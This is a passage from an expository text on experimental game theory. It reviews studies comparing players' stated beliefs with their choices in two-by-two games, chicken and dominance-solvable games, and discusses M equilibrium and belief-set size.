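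Changes in Column's beliefs affected how often Column chose the better action, even when those beliefs were at least 30 points from the threshold, where a small change can't affect which action is better. This weakens M equilibrium's case for tolerating wrong beliefs.

As X rose, Row players expected Left less often and Column players expected Top more often, and actual choices mostly changed in the same way. Row players' beliefs about Column were close to correct, with a slight pull towards 50%. Column players greatly overestimated the own-payoff effect on Row's choices. They expected Row to choose Top overwhelmingly when X was large and Bottom overwhelmingly when it was small, but Row's choices stayed fairly close to even in all six games.

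McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's choice data don't show why Column players sometimes chose Left when Row mostly chose Top. If those players were like Friedman and Ward's, whose typical error was to overestimate how likely Row was to choose Top, then underestimating it was not the usual reason.

Column players chose a best reply to their stated beliefs 85% of the time, and Row players 64%. Friedman and Ward compare these rates with the 75% that Nyarko and Schotter found in a similar game played many times with feedback. Column players had the easier task because their two prizes were equal, so they only had to decide which of Row's actions was more likely.

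Row players' errors violated monotonicity, the condition that players choose the better action more than half the time. With X = 80, Top is the better choice if Row thinks Left is more than 20% likely. At a belief of 25%, for example, Top is worth 20 on average and Bottom 15. But at beliefs just above 20%, most Row players chose Bottom. With X = 5, Bottom is better at any belief below 80%, but most Row players chose Top at beliefs between 61% and 80%. In all six games, most Row players chose the worse action over some range of beliefs next to the threshold, and that range usually included the most common beliefs.

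People behaved as if a prize four times as large were worth less than four times as much. If Row valued the prizes by their square roots, the thresholds in these two games would be 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/5 and 4/5, which would explain much of the pattern. But the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize, so ordinary risk aversion about money can't be the reason. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had found the same puzzle in Ochs's lottery-ticket data. Stated beliefs now rule out mistaken expectations as the explanation, because the players' choices were wrong even given those beliefs.

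Noisy beliefs and noisy choices were about equally important. Friedman and Ward first replaced each person's varying beliefs with that person's typical belief for the game, while allowing mistakes in choosing. They then kept the varying beliefs and assumed that people always chose the best reply to them. For Row players, both methods missed a person's actual choice frequencies by 12 percentage points on average. For Column players, the first method missed by 13 points and the second by 16. Without four people who almost always chose the worse action, those errors fall to 10 and 9. Guessing that everyone chose each action half the time would have missed by 36 to 41 points.

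If beliefs vary from moment to moment, people may act on a different belief from the one they stated. Wolff and Folli (2024) tested this idea by making people more uncertain about their beliefs, and found that their choices then contradicted their stated beliefs more often. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be best replies to a belief that had changed by the time the person chose, so a low rate of best replies doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore their beliefs.

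### Inferring beliefs from choices

Another approach is to infer players' beliefs from their choices instead of asking for them. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found a significant discrepancy between the beliefs people stated and those their choices implied. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, show what can be inferred from a player's choices when an experimenter changes only the opponent's payoffs. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot games, Column's payoffs were the same in all three versions, so any systematic change in Column's choices must come from a change in what Column expected Row to do.

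The test compares how far Column's choices moved with how far correct beliefs would have moved them. When Row's prize for Top was 320, Right was better for Column by 36.8 cents on average, given Row's actual choices. Column chose Right 84% of the time, so the logarithm of the odds of Right was 1.66. When the prize was 44, Right was worse by 33.6 cents and the log odds were −1.39. Dividing the log odds by Right's advantage in cents gives 0.045 in the first game and 0.041 in the second. A logit player with correct beliefs would have the same figure in both, and chance could easily produce the difference. Aguirregabiria and Xie did not reject correct beliefs for Column in any of their tests.

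There were only 25 Column players, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate bias. Still, the result fits well with Friedman and Ward's, because Column players in both experiments seem to have expected Row to pursue the larger prize. Nearly every Row player did so in Goeree and Holt's games, as Column expected, but Row's choices were much more even in Friedman and Ward's, so Column players there were wrong.

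The method can't identify Row's beliefs in these games because Row's own payoffs changed. A Row player who chose Top for a prize of 320 may have done so because they thought Left fairly likely or because they valued 320 very highly.

Aguirregabiria and Xie also apply the method to a coordination experiment, where people's beliefs appear less accurate. In one version, each of seven people could take a sure €3 or try for €15, which they received only if at least two-thirds of the others also tried. Given what people did, an attempt would succeed about 77% of the time, but they chose as if the chance were 36%. In another version, all the others had to try. The chance of success was then 7%, but people chose as if it were 27%. The 36% and 27% estimates depend on assuming that beliefs were correct in some versions of the game.

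### Stated beliefs in chicken

Little evidence exists on stated beliefs in chicken. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, asked 244 people to play a symmetric version online and say how others would choose. If both drivers swerve, each gets 30. If both go straight, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 70. Going straight has the higher average payoff when the chance that the other driver goes straight is below 2/3.

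| Own choice | Number of people | Average belief that others swerve | Average payoff from Swerve at that belief | Average payoff from Straight at that belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 162 | 59.9% | 26.0 | 41.9 |
| Straight | 82 | 43.3% | 24.3 | 30.3 |

Two-thirds of the people swerved, even though going straight pays more on average given either group's average belief. Risk aversion could explain much of that. A driver who values money by its square root should go straight only if they think the other driver is at least 61% likely to swerve. Those who swerved put that chance slightly lower, on average.

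It is harder to explain why people who swerved expected more swerving than those who went straight. Best replies would produce the opposite pattern, since going straight is best when the other driver is likely to swerve. Some people also care about the other driver's payoff, and Rubinstein and Salant didn't know who did in this game. They therefore ran a similar game, in which a safe action always pays 30 and a risky one pays 70 if the other player chooses the safe action and 0 if not. They asked people to rank the outcomes first, then looked at the 408 whose rankings put their own money first.

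People were still more likely to play safe when they expected more others to do so. Among those who chose before stating a belief, 44% played safe if they thought 20 to 39% of others would, and 85% did if they thought 80 to 99% would. Maximizing expected payoff would require the opposite, because the risky action is better once the chance that the other player plays safe exceeds 3/7. The link was weaker but in the same direction when people stated their beliefs first. Asking for beliefs first also made the safe choice slightly less common, at 63% of all participants instead of 68%.

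Rubinstein and Salant conclude that people expect others to be like themselves. This can be reasonable, because a person's own inclination is some evidence of what similar people will do. But a stated belief may then be partly a result of the choice, or share a cause with it, rather than being the reason for it. An experiment that finds beliefs and choices in agreement can't rule this out when the game rewards doing the same as the other player. In chicken, the pure equilibria have players doing different things, so players who act on their beliefs would tend to expect the opponent to do the opposite of what they do, while players who assume others are like themselves would tend to expect the same action.

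People may also expect drivers' choices to be linked. In *Correlated beliefs*, Cason, Sharma and Vadovič (2020) had 24 people play 11 two-by-two games against changing opponents without feedback, and paid 53 others to rank the four outcomes of each game by likelihood. Some rankings are impossible if the two players choose independently. For example, if Left is more likely than Right when Row chooses Top, it must also be more likely when Row chooses Bottom. In most of the games, at least 60% of the predictors gave rankings that independent choices could not produce, although the players' choices weren't linked in the way the predictors expected. Such rankings were more common in games with several equilibria and rare in matching pennies. When random draws from bingo cages determined the outcomes, they made up only 4 to 11% of rankings.

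Cason and colleagues cite Rubinstein and Salant, who had earlier found linked beliefs in hawk-dove too, though without properly paying participants for accuracy. Linked beliefs matter to an onlooker, such as the spectator betting on two drivers, but a driver still needs to estimate only the chance that the other goes straight.

### Does a larger belief set attract more play?

If people's beliefs vary widely, an action that is best under most beliefs should be popular. Goeree and Louis tested this in the two dominance-solvable games mentioned earlier, where each number is a player's own payoff.

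| Own choice | Game 1, other: R | B | Y | Game 2, other: R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 80 | 30 | 20 | 75 | 5 | 190 |
| **B** | 160 | 30 | 10 | 155 | 5 | 180 |
| **Y** | 10 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 200 |

In the first game, only about 17% of a player's possible beliefs support the equilibrium action, Y, and the rest support B. Over 15 rounds, average choices and average beliefs both lay in the M equilibrium with the largest belief set, where B is the most frequent action. In another game with a single equilibrium at Y, B is the best reply to about 90% of beliefs. Goeree and Louis found 62% of that game's choices in a similar region, which no logit equilibrium can reach.

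The second game has the same belief sets as the first because it differs only by constants added to each column. Yet players' beliefs were more scattered, some players came close to the equilibrium, and average choices lay outside every M equilibrium. Goeree and Louis suggest that the 200 each player gets when both choose Y drew attention to that outcome. When they grouped players' statements by similar beliefs, the choices in most groups matched or nearly matched the M equilibrium for those beliefs. The change in play therefore came largely from a change in beliefs, which one could not have predicted from the size of the belief sets.

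Goeree and García-Pola report a cleaner comparison between two three-player games, in which average beliefs didn't differ significantly but choices differed strongly. The set of beliefs that favours Y is much larger in one game than in the other and contains more of the beliefs people stated. In another of their games, this time for two players, an equilibrium with a small belief set did badly.

| Own choice | Other: R | Other: B | Other: Y | Share of beliefs that make it best | Average stated belief | Share who chose it |
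|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 10 | 120 | 10 | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| **B** | 10 | 100 | 240 | 92% | 53% | 71% |
| **Y** | 10 | 110 | 120 | 0% | 34% | 22% |

In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players choose R, but just 7% of people chose it. The belief set predicts the popularity of B well but not that of Y, which 22% chose although no belief makes it the single best action. Even when every belief supports the same action, some people choose another. In Rubinstein and Salant's prisoner's dilemma, 83% of the people who put their own money first chose the dominant action.

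Across all their games, Goeree and García-Pola found that 78% of stated beliefs pointed to the action that was actually best. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large each belief set was. In the game above, 92% of beliefs picked at random would point to B, so a high rate may mean that people predict well or that almost any prediction would do. The difference hardly matters for S equilibrium, which requires only that beliefs identify the best action.

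Chicken contradicts the prediction that outcomes supported by a larger area of beliefs occur more often. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, the beliefs that lead both drivers to go straight fill 4/9 of the square, and those that lead both to swerve fill 1/9. With two-thirds of people swerving, two players matched at random would both swerve about 44% of the time and both go straight about 11% of the time, the reverse of the two areas.

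The game in which 88% of people chose B, a result that regular quantal response equilibrium could not explain, is an even simpler counterexample. In that game, B and Y are each the best reply to half of all beliefs, yet only 6% of people chose Y. On average, people thought their opponent was 25% likely to choose R and 23% likely to choose Y, which gives B an expected payoff of 81.6 and Y one of 81.2. People may have preferred B for a reason unrelated to the size of its belief set. If the opponent chooses R or B, no action has a higher payoff than B, so a player who thinks Y unlikely can choose B without working out whether to expect R or B.
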